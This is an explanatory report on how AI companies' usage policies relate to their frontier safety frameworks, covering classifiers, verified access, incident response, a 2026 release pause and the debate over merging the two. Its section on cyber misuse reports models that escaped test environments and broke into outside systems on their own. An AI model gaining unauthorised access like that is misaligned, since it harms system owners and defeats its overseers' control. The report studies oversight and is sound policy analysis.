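Suppose someone with a basic scientific education uses a model to make a known chemical agent and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. Investigators conclude that the attacker could not have made the agent without the model. The companies' definitions are meant for judging risks in advance, but this example shows how large a harm each one requires.

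The incident is large enough to meet the threshold in OpenAI's compliance framework because it killed more than 50 people and the model materially contributed. If OpenAI had foreseen a material risk of such an attack before release, the framework would have required it to treat that risk as systemic and decide whether its safeguards made the risk acceptable.

Under the Preparedness Framework, 60 deaths do not count as severe harm. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the attack reached 3% of the required number. The model may still have crossed the High threshold because it helped a novice create a known chemical threat. OpenAI bases that threshold on the model's ability, which could have contributed to a much larger attack.

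Anthropic says its scaling policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves legal definitions, such as California's, to separate documents. The policy applies the phrase to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that kills 60 people is neither of these, but Anthropic's lower weapons threshold also depends on what a model could help people do. The attack would therefore be strong evidence that the model had reached that threshold if the same weapon had serious potential for catastrophic damage. Google has published no figure, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would call the harm significant or severe.

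An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 50 would meet California's definition, which counts both, but not OpenAI's figure, which counts only deaths. If 60 people died in separate incidents after conversations with a chatbot, neither California's definition nor OpenAI's figure would cover them. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk is open-ended, so the company could include such deaths, but it has not said that it would.

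## Late 2026: where the two sets of rules connect

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it can improve its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause in an essay of 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic uses classifiers to enforce its Usage Policy, so the release of its most capable models depended on improving an everyday safeguard.

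The two sets of rules also overlap in the subjects they cover, the evidence behind them and the protections that apply after release. The harm policies influence the frontier frameworks more than the reverse. None of the three companies' current usage policies or frameworks requires a framework review when an everyday harm becomes severe enough.

### Shared categories

The table compares the current usage policies with the main subjects of the frontier and compliance frameworks.

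| Subject | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's usage policy | Google's usage policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Bans making, acquiring, testing or planning to deploy them | Bans developing, procuring or using weapons, including these | No ban by name, but bans on facilitating terrorism, violence and illegal activities |
| Cyberattacks | Bans unauthorised access, malware and the disruption of critical infrastructure | Bans breaching other people's systems and malicious cyber activity | Bans malware, phishing and the disruption of infrastructure or services |
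| Harmful manipulation | Bans disinformation, networks of fake accounts, voter suppression and products that distort behaviour by manipulative means | Bans manipulating or deceiving people, political campaigning and election interference | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes, and deceiving people by passing off AI content as human work |
| Automated AI research and misalignment | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart |

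Where usage policies and frontier frameworks cover the same subjects, the usage policies treat potentially catastrophic acts much like ordinary ones. Google lists spam, phishing and malware in a single entry, and OpenAI lists malicious cyber activity with attempts to infringe intellectual property. A customer who writes a crude virus breaks these rules, although the virus may be far too weak to matter under either company's frontier framework.

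The last row is empty because a usage policy binds customers, while the danger from automated research arises largely inside the company that builds the model. In its scaling policy, Anthropic says that if a model could automate the work of top research teams, developers would probably need an "internal Usage Policy" for staff, with controls strong enough to stop employees, including the chief executive, from bypassing it. This is a recommendation for the whole industry and does not commit Anthropic to adopting such a policy.

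OpenAI has brought an argument from frontier safety into its rules for customers. Its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists a clarified ban on using OpenAI's models to train substitutes for them. OpenAI explains in the policy itself that capable models need safeguards proportionate to their risks before deployment, and that training on a model's outputs can pass on its abilities without its safeguards. The reasoning is sound, but the ban covers only such substitutes. Someone could pass dangerous abilities to a model that did not compete with OpenAI, so commercial interest probably also shaped the rule.

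There is some evidence that growing capabilities lead to new usage rules. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributed that year's changes partly to the growing capabilities of the company's products, and one group of changes dealt with cybersecurity and agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). Google, by contrast, last modified its usage policy in December 2024, nine months before it added harmful manipulation to its frontier framework. The policy already banned some forms of political deception, so Google may have seen no need to change it.

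The overlap in subjects between the two sets of rules is well documented at all three companies. It is much harder to establish that a change in one document causes a change in the other, and Anthropic's 2025 update is the best example of this difficulty.

### Shared safeguards

The companies rely on many of the same safeguards both to enforce their usage policies and to support the claim that a dangerous model is safe enough to release. These include classifiers, account bans, verified access and threat investigations.

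Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models that it prompts or trains to recognise particular violations. Several can run at once during a conversation. If one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add an instruction to the main model's prompt to steer the answer, and in a few cases it stops the answer. Staff also investigate patterns of violations and may warn the user or close the account.

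The scaling policy relies on the same kind of system. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first "Constitutional Classifiers" it used for this purpose. It also plans to let trusted users bypass some filters and to use threat intelligence to keep checking for ways around its protections. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons, it plans to apply protections at least this strong to a wider range of uses.

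Each measure makes up for a weakness in another. A classifier can block a request, but an attacker can rephrase it and try again. A ban interrupts those attempts, but only if the attacker can't easily open another account. Anthropic therefore prohibits people from using several accounts to avoid detection or returning under a new account after a ban. Investigators look for attackers the automatic systems missed, and Anthropic can use what they learn to improve its classifiers.

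A filter strict enough to stop someone from making a pathogen more dangerous would also block some vaccine research. With verified access, scientists identify themselves and explain their work, and the company can relax the filter for them while keeping it strict for everyone else. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program for this purpose and a similar programme for cybersecurity. It may also agree on different restrictions with some government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately reduce the potential harm.

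OpenAI grants partners exceptions to some of its usage rules case by case. It considers who the partner is, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models.

These exceptions matter under a frontier framework because a trusted user with fewer restrictions can do more damage than an ordinary user. A malicious person might also gain access to the account. A company arguing that its safeguards make a model safe has to consider these exceptions as well as the strength of the filters on other users.

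Google includes account enforcement in both sets of rules. On its support page, Google says people who repeatedly break its rules for generative AI products may lose some access to those products or to their Google account. Its frontier framework lists account moderation, user verification, monitoring and fixing known jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's restrictions) among possible safeguards against severe misuse. A penalty for repeated violations may deter a spammer, but it would come too late if someone needed only one good answer to build a weapon. For the gravest misuse, account penalties can therefore only supplement protections that stop the first attempt.

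OpenAI's compliance framework contains a similar list. After releasing a model, OpenAI uses classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations to judge whether the model needs further protections against systemic risks. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages. OpenAI first isolates models during research, then tests and closely monitors them when its own staff use them, and in the last stage protects against large-scale misuse.

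OpenAI now also requires "activation classifiers" in its most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. These classifiers check a model's internal activity for warning signs. They resemble the filters on customers' conversations, but they are meant to catch misbehaviour by the model.

Researchers outside the companies have described much the same set of tools. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers filtering dangerous material from training data, additional safety training, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. Monitoring and access control are also common ways to enforce a usage policy, and the safety training includes teaching a model to refuse.

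All three companies document that everyday safeguards support their work on severe risks, but they give less detail about how that work helps with everyday harms. A classifier technique developed for biological weapons might also catch fraud more reliably, and a jailbreak found in weapons testing may also get past safeguards on self-harm. Google says the measures in its framework are not only for models that might pose severe risks, but does not explain how they have helped with everyday harms.

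The standard of proof also differs. Anthropic's scaling policy recommends that developers make a strong case that people cannot reliably bypass protections against weapons misuse. It has no comparable recommendation for harassment or spam, so a filter good enough for those may not be good enough for weapons.

### Cyber misuse at Anthropic

The cybersecurity rules in Anthropic's usage policy depend largely on permission. The policy prohibits creating malware, secretly intercepting communications, and looking for flaws in a system without the owner's authorisation. It permits legal security research on systems that the user owns or has permission to test.

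Anthropic often cannot tell from a conversation whether a user has permission to test a program. Two users might send Claude identical requests to examine the same program for weaknesses, one employed by its owner and the other planning to break in. A rule that is clear to both users may therefore be very difficult to enforce with a classifier.

Anthropic restricts some legitimate work as well as prohibited uses. According to its *Transparency Hub* (2026), its cybersecurity safeguards cover activities with little defensive value, such as developing ransomware, and activities that both attackers and defenders need, such as finding vulnerabilities. Professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program for permission to do the second kind of work on some models.

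Anthropic similarly gave selected organisations access to its model Mythos Preview. Launch partners in its Project Glasswing programme used the model for defensive security work. Anthropic then extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find flaws in their own systems and in open-source ones.

Filters that check one request at a time can miss attacks divided into small, innocent-looking steps. Anthropic looks for these attacks using the same account-level summaries that can reveal influence operations. Its investigators also look for unusual spikes in activity, compare their findings with outside reports, and monitor hacker forums and other places where attackers might gather. Anthropic publishes some of the results in threat intelligence reports.

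In its risk assessments before a model's release, Anthropic tests how much the model could help an attacker and how well safeguards work against the threats the company has identified. Cyber risks fall under the compliance framework because the scaling policy has no threshold for them.

This arrangement works best when a person is responsible for the misuse. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Johnson described a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked into outside systems while pursuing an objective. A customer who deliberately broke into those systems would have violated the Usage Policy, but the policy does not bind the model. If a model does this on its own, Anthropic has to treat it as a failure of training, monitoring or security.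 The closest threshold in the scaling policy, for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, covers only sabotage that could make a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

### Shared evidence

Google gives the fullest description of how evidence from everyday use can enter a frontier framework. In version 3.1, Google draws on such evidence at several points:

1. To identify possible risks, staff consult Google's internal risk taxonomies, along with its own experts, outside research and information about the models. They then decide which risks could be significant or severe.
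2. To assess a model, they may consider what Google has learned from monitoring products already in use, as well as the results of capability tests.
3. To judge whether the safeguards are sufficient, they may look at how often people have attempted related misuse and how serious it was. Frequent attempts call for stronger protections.
4. After release, information about new incidents can lead Google to revise its assessment.

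The first step is the broadest, because a list of harms that includes bullying or self-harm could in principle suggest a new domain for the framework. For the later steps, Google refers mainly to incidents in the four domains it already covers. A rise in attempted cyberattacks would therefore count as evidence, but it is unclear where a rise in conversations about self-harm would fit. Google does not publish its internal taxonomies, so outsiders can't check how much they influence the choice of domains.

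Records of past misuse can also mislead. A low number of recorded attempts may mean that few people want to misuse the model, that Google has failed to detect attempts, or that attackers are waiting for a more capable model. Google treats this evidence as one factor among several, which is sensible given these uncertainties.

Some evidence may also inform the harm policies. Google says that what it learns from monitoring helps it improve its tools, training, processes and policies. It does not specify which policies, so this link is less well documented than the one between incidents and the framework.

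OpenAI's compliance framework describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which OpenAI says covers several types of incident, including some that aren't serious enough for the law to require a report. The plan brings together reports from automated monitoring, employees, users' support tickets, regulators, journalists, and reviews of activity on and off OpenAI's services.

OpenAI first decides whether a report is a safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then contain the problem and investigate its cause, scope and effects. Afterwards OpenAI works on longer-term fixes, considers whether it must notify the authorities, and may review the incident for lessons. A separate plan may cover cybersecurity incidents.

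An investigation can also affect OpenAI's view of systemic risk, because the company's risk assessments draw on serious incidents and monitoring after release. The incident plan thus gives OpenAI a documented way to collect evidence about many kinds of harm and use some of it in its compliance framework. However, OpenAI does not list all the incident types, so it is unclear whether a cluster of users with worsening delusions would qualify. It also does not explain how the plan's severity ratings relate to the thresholds in the Preparedness Framework.

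Anthropic's threat investigations have produced evidence about one of the gravest risks that the frameworks cover. In the biological misuse section of its September 2026 threat intelligence report, Anthropic disclosed five cases of people who hid which country they were in and sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reported on these cases.

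These cases show that people attempt the kind of misuse that Anthropic's weapons thresholds are meant to address. They do not establish the total number of attempts, since investigators count only those they find. A request also does not prove that the user could have made a weapon with Claude's help. Anthropic still needs capability tests to estimate that, so a good risk assessment uses both kinds of evidence.

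### System cards

Anthropic publishes its results for both kinds of test together. According to the company, the system card for each new model family reports on bias, compliance with the Usage Policy, and the models' abilities in areas such as weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also discusses catastrophic risks in its risk reports, which go beyond test results to cover threats, safeguards and the overall level of risk. It has no equivalent series on everyday harms.

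OpenAI's system cards also combine the two. The 2024 card for GPT-4o covered false information and conspiracy theories as well as the ratings under the Preparedness Framework. A card can also be updated for an everyday harm alone, as in October 2025, when OpenAI published an addendum to the GPT-5 card about the model's responses to people in distress. Google's model cards are shorter, and Google publishes the full results in separate safety reports.

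Publishing the two kinds of result in one document makes them easier to compare, but it does not mean the company weighed them together. A card may report that a model answers some questions about suicide badly and that it falls below every capability threshold, but the framework attaches a consequence only to the second result.

### Anthropic's release pause

In the passage Johnson quoted, Amodei wrote that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause on general release had already delayed some launches. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause.

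It is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no specific incident had prompted the delay. It is meant to improve alignment and make the model's weights harder to steal, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Alignment and weight security fall mainly under the frontier framework, whereas misuse classifiers serve both sets of rules.

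Amodei did not name the harms that the inadequate classifiers were supposed to prevent. The word "misuse" does not identify them, because Anthropic's classifiers cover many kinds of misuse, including spam. The reference to more capable models suggests a danger that grows with ability. That fits cyberattacks and biological weapons better than harassment, which even a fairly weak model can write. Johnson's article also mentioned concern about misuse and hacking. Cyber or biological misuse is therefore the most likely explanation, but this is an inference.

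It is also unclear which of Anthropic's policies led to the decision. The scaling policy calls for robust classifiers against weapons misuse, and since version 3.1 it has stated that Anthropic may pause development even when the policy doesn't require it. A cyber problem would more naturally fall under the compliance framework. Anthropic may also have made the decision without relying on any written rule.

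Whatever the reason, Anthropic treated the quality of its classifiers as a release condition. This is stronger evidence of a connection than a list of safeguards in a policy, because the company accepted delays that Amodei called "costly". But outsiders cannot check when Anthropic has met the condition, because Amodei gave no score or other measure of how good the classifiers must be.

The pause applies to general release, so Anthropic can still give a model to a smaller group, as it did with Mythos Preview. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had limited its employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The company can therefore hold back a model at different stages for different reasons.

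In August, Anthropic had taken a less cautious public position than OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The November decision may be consistent with that view, because the August statement assumed the safeguards would be in place. But it suggests that Anthropic later found at least one type of safeguard harder to get right than it had expected, or raised the standard.

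The decision may also benefit the harm policies. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Better classifiers and monitoring could help with fraud and child safety as well as severe misuse, depending on which problems the new staff work on.

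OpenAI and Google have fewer documented connections of this kind. OpenAI has said that both dangerous capabilities and problems with a model's behaviour can block a launch, but it has described different procedures for them. Google says it may apply stricter protections than its frontier framework calls for because of other considerations, but it does not describe a case in which an everyday harm delayed a frontier model.

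### When an everyday harm gets worse

Suppose reports of users developing delusions after long conversations with a chatbot tripled within three months. All three companies could respond under their harm policies by retraining the model, changing its instructions or improving its classifiers. It is less certain whether the increase would also lead to a review under their frontier frameworks.

At Google, staff could raise the problem when they look for new risks. The company commits to keep assessing whether other domains could involve significant or severe harm. It also reviews the framework at least once a year, after which it may add a domain or a capability level. Google does not specify how many reports, injuries or affected users would require it to consider an addition. Its ordinary monitoring under the framework might not detect the increase, because delusions are not among the framework's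 four domains.

OpenAI would have a clearer way to investigate the reports if they counted as safety incidents under its response plan. It might then consider the problem a systemic risk, since the definition of systemic risk is open-ended. But the problem would have to meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to become a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. A finding that an incident was severe would not be enough, and OpenAI has not published a rule requiring an assessment against the criteria after such a finding.

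Anthropic comes close to describing a connection on its Transparency Hub. It says it regularly updates its Usage Policy and adjusts how it identifies and assesses risks in response to how people use its models. Information about an everyday harm could therefore change what Anthropic looks for. But the company does not say what would trigger a change to the scaling policy, who would have to propose it or how long the review could take.

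A harm is easier to deal with if a framework already covers it, because the companies have ways to reassess known dangers but rely on discretion to recognise new ones. If attempted cyberattacks tripled, for example, Google could include them in its assessment of whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and OpenAI and Anthropic could reconsider the cyber risks in their compliance frameworks.

The companies may have unpublished internal rules, and staff can raise a concern without a formal trigger. Discretion is also useful because a sudden rise in reports may reflect news coverage or a new reporting form rather than more harm. But without a published trigger, outsiders cannot tell whether a company decided against adding an everyday harm to its framework or never considered it.

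## Should the two sets of rules be merged?

None of the three companies has published a rule for moving an everyday harm into its frontier framework, and people disagree about whether they should. OpenAI and Anthropic defend narrow frameworks for the worst dangers. Some critics reply that narrow frameworks push present harms aside, and want every harm judged on the same terms. Others would keep the specialist tests but combine the results in one risk management process. Much of this debate has been about AI safety as a field of research, so some of the arguments apply only indirectly to company documents.

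### The case for separation

Companies deal with fraud and harassment every day, but they may never face an attack with an engineered pathogen. If one team handled everything from one list, the daily cases would probably take up most of its time. OpenAI's high bar for severe harm and Anthropic's narrow scaling policy are both meant to reserve attention for dangers that have not yet happened.

In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, Mike Solana, a vice-president at the investment firm Founders Fund, called it "totally absurd" to confuse existential risk with the question of whether an image generator shows enough Muslim women in headscarves when a user asks for a car mechanic. These problems do differ enormously in severity, but Solana picked a mild example, and harm policies also cover child abuse and suicide. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that people should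 judge all efforts to reduce harm from AI on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions. The severity of a harm is one of the merits of an effort to reduce it, so a company could accept this principle and still spend far more on preventing pandemics than on the diversity of its images.

Defenders of separation can also point out that nobody can find an unprecedented harm by counting past cases. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University who co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, criticizes the split but accepts part of this point. Kasirzadeh (2024) notes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that data on unprecedented risks may be scarce or unreliable, and that scenarios and expert interviews are useful where data are lacking. Companies therefore need different methods for pathogens and for harassment, but they don't need to keep the evidence separate, because records of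 attempted misuse can inform both.

Another argument concerns "if-then" commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company built its original policy on these commitments, under which it should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of capability. Such a commitment works only if the company can tell when a model has exceeded that level, which favours a short list of measurable dangers.

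Anthropic's experience suggests that a short list is not enough. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause and that one executive saw little sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead". Measurement was also a problem. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Tech Policy Press, 2024) identified six such challenges in the companies' frameworks. Anthropic now writes that it cannot specify in detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

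Adding bias or emotional dependence to the list would probably make the measurement problem worse. But a merged document could reserve its if-then rules for a few dangers and handle the rest differently. The need for firm commitments is therefore a stronger reason to have few thresholds than to have two documents.

Finally, protecting a model's weights requires security specialists and is a different job from moderating users. A thief who copies the weights can run the model on private computers, where the company can't close accounts or screen requests with a classifier. Anthropic nevertheless recommends that developers address product misuse and weight theft in one argument. For models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons, a developer should show that neither its products nor stolen weights would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause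 a catastrophe. The suggested measures include catching Usage Policy violations and placing central controls on outside applications and software updates. Different teams can do this work and still contribute to the same assessment.

### The case for merging them

Critics of the focus on catastrophe became prominent in 2023. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for serious discussion of "actual risks" and described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive. In July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a more measured argument in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They observed that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the trust and safety teams that dealt with harms from existing systems.

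Lazar and Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate for both current and potential dangers, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit them. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying AI's risks within the broader social systems that AI is part of. The question in their title is about power as well as method. If the people who test models for dangerous abilities also define safety, they may leave out harms that a model test cannot detect.

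A broader definition might not solve this problem. On 1 November 2023, as Britain's AI Safety Summit began, US Vice President Kamala Harris called on governments to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noted that many people applauded her reference to current harms, but objected that the speech still tied policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". A merger inside a company could have a similar problem. If Anthropic added discrimination to its scaling policy but left the tests and decisions to specialists in catastrophic risk, the same group would still set the policy's terms.

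Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, has made this criticism of Anthropic. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on possible future catastrophes and too little on harm from current technology, such as chatbots' everyday errors. She also accused Anthropic of dropping a "veneer of safety" to show that it was "open for business". The press report that quotes her lists fraud schemes, attempts to create malware and the theft of Mexican government data as past misuses of Claude.

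Khlaaf is right about the emphasis of the scaling policy, which contains no threshold for fraud or factual mistakes. Anthropic says its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts cover other concerns. That is a reasonable reply for fraud and data theft, which the Usage Policy already bans. These cases suggest that enforcement sometimes fails, and moving the ban to another document would not fix that. The reply is weaker for a chatbot's own errors. Anthropic has to address those through training and testing, and it has published no error rate that would stop a release.

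### Whether attention is scarce

These criticisms rest on the claim that a focus on unlikely but enormous future risks takes talent, funding and attention away from harms that already fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Roytburg and Miller (2025) call this the Distraction Argument in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. If this is true of AI companies, a merged scheme might help by making work on the two kinds of harm compete openly for the same resources. Otherwise, one of the main reasons for a merger disappears.

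Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the claim on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the United Kingdom. Some participants read five news headlines about existential risks, others five about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated possible outcomes of AI, judging whether AI could cause them in the first study, how likely they were and how large their impact would be in the second, and all three in the third.

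Headlines about existential risk made people more inclined to think AI could cause an existential catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the second study, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale after reading such headlines, a drop just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest study found no such drop. Participants in all groups thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

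*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining each premise of the Distraction Argument. It finds the claims largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not fallen and has sometimes grown alongside discussion of existential risk. It allows that some distraction is possible.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public forget about bias or job losses. But *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They did not study budgets or staffing, and an engineer who spends a week on biological tests cannot spend the same week on child safety.

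Lazar and Nelson's point about trust and safety teams is closer to what happens inside companies, but it does not establish that work on catastrophic risk caused the cuts. The money could have gone to building models. Companies can also move resources from building models to safety work, as Anthropic began doing with some staff in late 2026. Researchers would need figures for staff and spending on each kind of harm over several years to settle the question.

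### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

The most developed argument for connecting the two schemes comes from Kasirzadeh. An existential catastrophe, in Kasirzadeh's definition, is human extinction or a decline from which humanity can never recover its potential to thrive. People usually imagine a "decisive" event, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources it needs to pursue a badly chosen goal. Kasirzadeh proposes a second, "accumulative" path, and the argument for it has five main premises:

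1. AI systems can cause many harms that are serious but not existential, including manipulation, security threats, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights.
2. These harms affect economic, political and military systems that depend on one another, so damage in one system can spread to the rest.
3. The harms can reinforce each other. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
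4. Repeated damage makes institutions less able to correct problems, until a fairly modest shock can set off a chain of failures.
5. Because modern societies are so closely connected, the resulting collapse could be global and permanent.

If all five hold, an existential catastrophe could develop from harms that are not individually existential. Kasirzadeh concludes that organisations that assess social risks and catastrophic risks in separate frameworks may miss dangers that build up between them, and calls this "the risk fragmentation problem".

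In a scenario set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake images and propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then disables power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents a coordinated response, and regional conflicts grow into wars. OpenAI's and Google's frontier frameworks already have thresholds for cyberattacks, so they might help prevent the attack, but they would not track the years of economic and political damage that made it so destructive.

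The premises are not equally well supported. The second is credible because Kasirzadeh cites research on power grids and automated trading, where a small failure can spread through a connected system. The third and fourth apply the same pattern to whole societies. That is plausible, but Kasirzadeh argues mainly from a scenario, which can show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is. Kasirzadeh calls for computer simulations to test the idea further.

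One objection to the fifth premise is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is strong evidence that a local crisis can become global, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most of the systems it disrupted recovered.

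A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic, and that better monitoring could detect warning signs. Such monitoring may be a sensible aim for governments and researchers, but a company cannot yet use it as a release condition because nobody has established which signs should stop a launch. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of particular thresholds to other work.

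Harms that add up also differ from harms that interact. The earlier calculation for a chatbot with a billion users added separate injuries. To support Kasirzadeh's argument, researchers would need evidence that one kind of harm makes another more likely or harder to repair. A company could accept that thousands of separate deaths count as severe harm and still doubt that disinformation and unemployment could together end civilisation.

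Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk could partly cover the accumulative path, since it includes the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", but none of the thresholds in the company's scaling policy measures such gradual damage. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk could have existential effects. The accumulative argument is a reason for companies to watch for dangerous combinations of harms, but not to treat every biased answer as a step towards collapse.

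### Specialist tests in one risk process

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development, combined with many separate bodies that monitor particular sectors and share what they find, rather than a single set of controls for everything. In a company, this would mean keeping biological tests and bias tests with their own specialists but having someone review the results together to look for connections.

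Critics of the frontier frameworks have asked for something similar for other reasons. The forum post *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* objects that Anthropic's approach had no process to make its risk assessment comprehensive. A combined process would at least give staff a regular occasion to ask which dangers the existing categories leave out.

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) offers some indirect evidence on whether merging the rules is practical. It reviews 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorts them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", meaning errors caused by faulty or unusual data. Papers on existential risk were a small part of the smallest group. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that safety work is much broader than its public image, and that this narrow image may exclude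 useful researchers and create resistance among people who doubt predictions of extinction.

That conclusion depends partly on the search method. "Robust" was one of the main search terms, which would bring in many papers on noisy data. The search ended in November 2023 and left out most of the preprints and forum posts in which people discuss catastrophic risk. The review is good evidence that engineers were already studying many kinds of safety problem together, but weaker evidence about the balance of work at AI companies.

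Roytburg and Miller studied who works with whom in AI safety and AI ethics. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 about either field. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. 16.9% of safety and ethics researchers could be linked through a chain of five or fewer collaborations, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

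The gap is real but smaller than the paper's word "schism" suggests. The most connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest links between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller present as a sign of fragility. When the field labels were assigned at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration arises because a few researchers generally have many co-authors. Of the authors with two or more papers, 51% had used keywords from both fields, so a company that wanted people who understand both subjects would have plenty of candidates.

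In a later study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found little engagement between the ethics and safety fields. They used a language model to score 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers on how much each engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas, and they checked 272 of the papers themselves. Kasirzadeh now also lists an affiliation with Google DeepMind.

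| How the paper treats the other field | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: little or no discussion of it | 3,373 |
| Coexistence: topics from both fields, but little engagement with the other's arguments | 72 |
| Bridging: substantial engagement and an attempt to connect the two | 59 |
| Confrontation: direct criticism without an attempt to connect the two | 32 |

The study excludes 19 further papers because their full text was unavailable. The 95.4% of papers classed as disengaged include technical papers that had no particular reason to mention the other field, so the subjects of the bridging papers are more informative than that share. About 31% of the 59 bridging papers dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None dealt with resistance to adversarial attacks, which 20% of the disengaged papers covered. Researchers have connected the fields mostly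 on questions of values, but a company running a joined process would also need to connect technical safeguards.

Joint review is most clearly needed where one safeguard creates another harm. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding, reported in DeepMind's 2021 taxonomy, that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. They recommend systematic studies of how safeguards interact and who bears the resulting harm. If separate teams test a model's toxicity filter and its fairness, each may approve a change without seeing its full effect. A joint review could catch the problem without requiring experts on bias to run biological tests.

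A joint process has its own risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that people may invoke another field's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing what they do. They add that independent lines of research can preserve useful differences, and that bridging could weaken AI governance in some cases. An organisation could reduce these risks by letting each specialist group publish its own findings and disagree with the joint assessment. That would add work and might slow some releases. None of these studies measures whether the resulting decisions would be better.

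### Whether one scale can compare unlike harms

A full merger would eventually require a company to compare deaths with discrimination or lost autonomy. One common method multiplies the probability of a harm by its cost. Kasirzadeh gives the example of a chatbot that has a 1% chance of giving incorrect medical advice, with an average liability claim of $500,000:

expected cost = 0.01 × $500,000 = $5,000 per consultation

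The method works here because both parts of the calculation are numbers and the harm can be measured in money. A company could also put a price on discrimination by adding up legal settlements, but the total would measure the company's payments rather than people's losses, and it would leave out anyone who never found out that a model had treated them unfairly. Lost autonomy is even harder to price, because a person may not notice that their judgement has changed, or may disagree with others about whether the change was a loss.

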